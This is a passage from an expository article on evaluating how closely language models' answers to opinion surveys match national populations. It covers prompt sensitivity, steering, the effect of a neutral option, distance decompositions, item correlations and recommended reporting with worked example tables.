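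The stability test used 180 opinion questions with data from 15 countries. It reversed the response options and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option. On a 0-to-1 scale, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A match based on one of these layouts could therefore depend more on the layout than on any difference between countries. The comparison doesn't show how far an average over all the layouts would be from its true value.

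They also tested a less direct measure. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs of letters. They varied whether the models compared the letters or rated them separately, the number of points on the scale, the role the model played, and whether it gave reasons first. Of the 24 combinations of change and cultural dimension, 14 showed a statistically significant effect. The largest effect, 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, came from asking for reasons and was on long-term against short-term orientation. Asking for reasons had an effect of only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy.

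Some of these changes give a person a reason to answer differently. A hiring manager and a job applicant might value different things in a letter, though Khan and colleagues argue that the two shouldn't disagree about its quality. An answer that changes when the options are reversed is clearer evidence of error, because the order of the options gives no such reason.

To test extrapolation, the researchers used a questionnaire that scores countries on six cultural dimensions. They grouped 65 countries by all six scores, then repeated the grouping with every smaller set of dimensions. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the full grouping barely better than chance. This held for both the models' simulated answers and the human data, so it isn't a defect of language models. A close match on a few issues is therefore weak evidence of a match on others, even for a perfectly measured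 respondent. Agreement rose above 0.8 with more dimensions, partly because a set of five dimensions shares most of its data with the full set of six.

The steering test had the most negative result. Khan and colleagues told each model to answer as someone from a particular country and measured the distance between its answers and human answers. With a prompt from an earlier study, this distance averaged 6.14 times the distance between two countries, and with a prompt that software had optimized on human data, it was 1.94 times. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a steered model.

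The ratio of 1.94 is less damaging than it looks, because a model at temperature 0 gives a single answer to each item, while a country's answer is presumably an average over many people. If individual answers within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, a real respondent would typically be 0.3 from their country's average. Two countries would typically be 0.114 × √2, or 0.16, apart, so the ratio for a real person would be about 1.9. The ratio of 6.14 is far too large to explain this way.

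Finally, Khan and colleagues showed that a finding can appear or disappear depending on whether a neutral option is offered. Mazeika's team had used forced choices between two outcomes and reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues compared lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option and again found a ranking. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison. Removing the neutral option changes the question, so the two prompts are not equivalent. The forced choice may reveal a real tendency to break ties in one direction, but it can't show that the model treats the difference as important.

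### Why some studies find stable matches

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found a much more reassuring result. They compared eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with 66 countries and territories on 144 World Values Survey items. They scored how well each model matched each country or territory, then changed the prompt and scored the matches again. They shuffled the options, cut the number of sample answers from five to three, or changed the percentages in those samples. Scores from the original and changed prompts correlated at 0.966 to 0.998.

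Part of the difference from Khan and colleagues' results probably comes from the task. The models in this study wrote down the percentage of people who would choose each option instead of choosing one themselves. A tendency to pick the last option has less effect on a list of percentages. The models were also told to rely on their understanding of how humans may respond, so their answers may reflect knowledge of public opinion more than any views of their own.

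Steering also worked better here. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as people in China would, its match with China rose from 0.835 to 0.895, where 1 is a perfect match. This design compares two distributions, which avoids the mismatch between a single answer and a national average.

But a high correlation across countries doesn't show that a model's nearest country is stable. For squared gaps, we can see why by writing $m$ for the model's list of answers, $h_c$ for country $c$'s, and $\bar{h}$ for the average over all countries:

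$$\|m - h_c\|^2 = \|m - \bar{h}\|^2 + \|h_c - \bar{h}\|^2 - 2(m - \bar{h})\cdot(h_c - \bar{h})$$

The first term on the right is the same for every country. The second is the country's distance from the human average, which does not depend on the model. Only the last term depends on whether the model and the country differ from that average in the same direction. If some countries are much farther from the average than others, the second term dominates and the scores correlate highly whatever the model answers.

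In this invented example, a model answers 5.5 and 5 to two items in one layout, and 4.5 and 5 in another:

| Country | Mean on item 1 | Mean on item 2 | Mean squared gap, first layout | Mean squared gap, second layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R | 5 | 8 | 4.625 | 4.625 |
| S | 5 | 2 | 4.625 | 4.625 |

The two columns of gaps correlate at 0.987, but the nearest country changes from P to Q and the model's lean on the first item reverses.

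Liu and colleagues used a different distance but report a similar tendency for models to match a country better when the average human distribution also matched it well. The top scores were also close together. DeepSeek-R1's match was 0.8972 with the United States, 0.8948 with Chile and 0.7855 with Egypt, its lowest. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.025 across countries, which would fit that range, the correlation of 0.9885 after shuffling the options implies typical deviations of about 0.004. That is more than the gap between the United States and Chile but far less than either country's gap with Egypt.

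Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, also found that prompts mattered less than the population. They asked ten models to answer World Values Survey items as someone from each of ten countries, using six prompts. They then compared agreement among the models with agreement among real respondents. They describe the effect of the prompt as small compared with the effects of the subject and of whether a country was ethnically diverse.

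The evidence for this comparison is fairly weak because the researchers judged it from a graph and did not estimate variance components. Country type had a clear effect in only one of the 12 subject areas after correction for multiple tests. Five of the six prompts asked, in slightly different words, for a culturally typical answer from a person in the named country, and none of them reversed the options. Pooling ten models can also hide a prompt's effect if it shifts their answers in opposite directions. The study is reasonable evidence that minor rewording has a limited effect on agreement among models, but it provides little evidence about the position of any one model.

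### Matching averages without matching people

Most survey-matching scores are computed one item at a time, so they don't measure whether answers to different items are correlated the way people's answers are. In many populations, for example, people who consider religion important are more likely to oppose abortion. A set of simulated respondents could match the average on both items while showing no correlation between them, or a much stronger one than people show.

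Libovický measured this by treating each conversation as one respondent. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in each of many conversations, and he correlated its answers to every pair of items across those conversations. He then calculated the distance between this table of correlations and the corresponding human table. Distances ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries, and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and countries.

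The Mistral model that matched the American averages most closely, with a mean squared difference of only 0.022, was among the worse matches on correlation distance, at 1.62. Its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's were, as if each simulated respondent followed a simple script. Some of this may come from the model reading its own earlier answers in the conversation. Correlations estimated from a limited number of runs also contain error, which inflates the correlation distance as it does a squared difference. The comparison is therefore fairest when the number of conversations equals the number of human respondents.

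Pothugunta and Lalor found a related problem on religious values. In the five more diverse countries, the models' combined answers matched the human consensus on every item after rounding, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. An evaluator who uses a model to simulate a population should therefore report a measure of these patterns along with the average match. These patterns matter less for a claim about a model's own average position.

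### How to report a match

The evaluator should calculate the score over all items separately for each prompt variant. The variation between these scores then includes the combined effect of errors that affect many items at once, such as a preference for the last option. A pilot study can show how many variants are needed.

Suppose a model answers a questionnaire under six variants, and the evaluator calculates its mean squared difference from two countries:

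| Variant | Country P | Country Q | Q minus P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.060 | −0.002 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.074 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.054 | −0.001 |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| Mean | 0.057 | 0.062 | 0.005 |

The averages in the last row still contain the error variance of a single variant. To remove it, the evaluator calculates the sample variance of each item's answers across the six variants, averages these variances over the items, and subtracts the result from both distances. If the average variance is 0.010, the corrected distances are 0.047 and 0.052. The difference between the countries stays at 0.005 because the same error affects both.

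Based on the variation across the six variants, the 95% interval for country P runs from 0.048 to 0.066 before the correction, and from 0.038 to 0.056 after it if we treat the 0.010 correction as known. The claim that P is closer than Q should be judged by the interval for the difference, which runs from −0.001 to 0.011. This interval is narrower than the two separate intervals would suggest, because variants that move the model away from P tend to move it away from Q too.

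These intervals include only the uncertainty from the prompts. To include the uncertainty in the survey, the evaluator can repeat the calculation many times, resampling respondents within each country each time. The evaluator should keep the items fixed if the claim is only about this questionnaire, but resample them too if it covers a wider subject.

The evaluator should also report how often the conclusion changes across prompt variants. Here P is the nearest country in four variants and Q in two. The data support the claim that the model is close to both countries, but not that it is closest to P. For each pair of models, the evaluator can likewise report the share of variants in which the first is closer to the population than the second. With only six variants these shares are rough, so the evaluator should include the counts.

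A distance of 0.047 means little without reference points, such as the distance between two similar countries, the distance between two very different ones, and the distance that uniform answers would get. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers preregister their design, and that someone then try to overturn the result with other reasonable prompts.

If the report names a nearest country, it should make clear that this means nearest to the country's survey data, rather than to the model's own ratings for that country. Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models to rate the everyday scenarios without naming a society. For three of the models, these ratings were closest to the ones the same model gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the ratings with the surveys, the United States ranked between 4th and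 24th out of 90.
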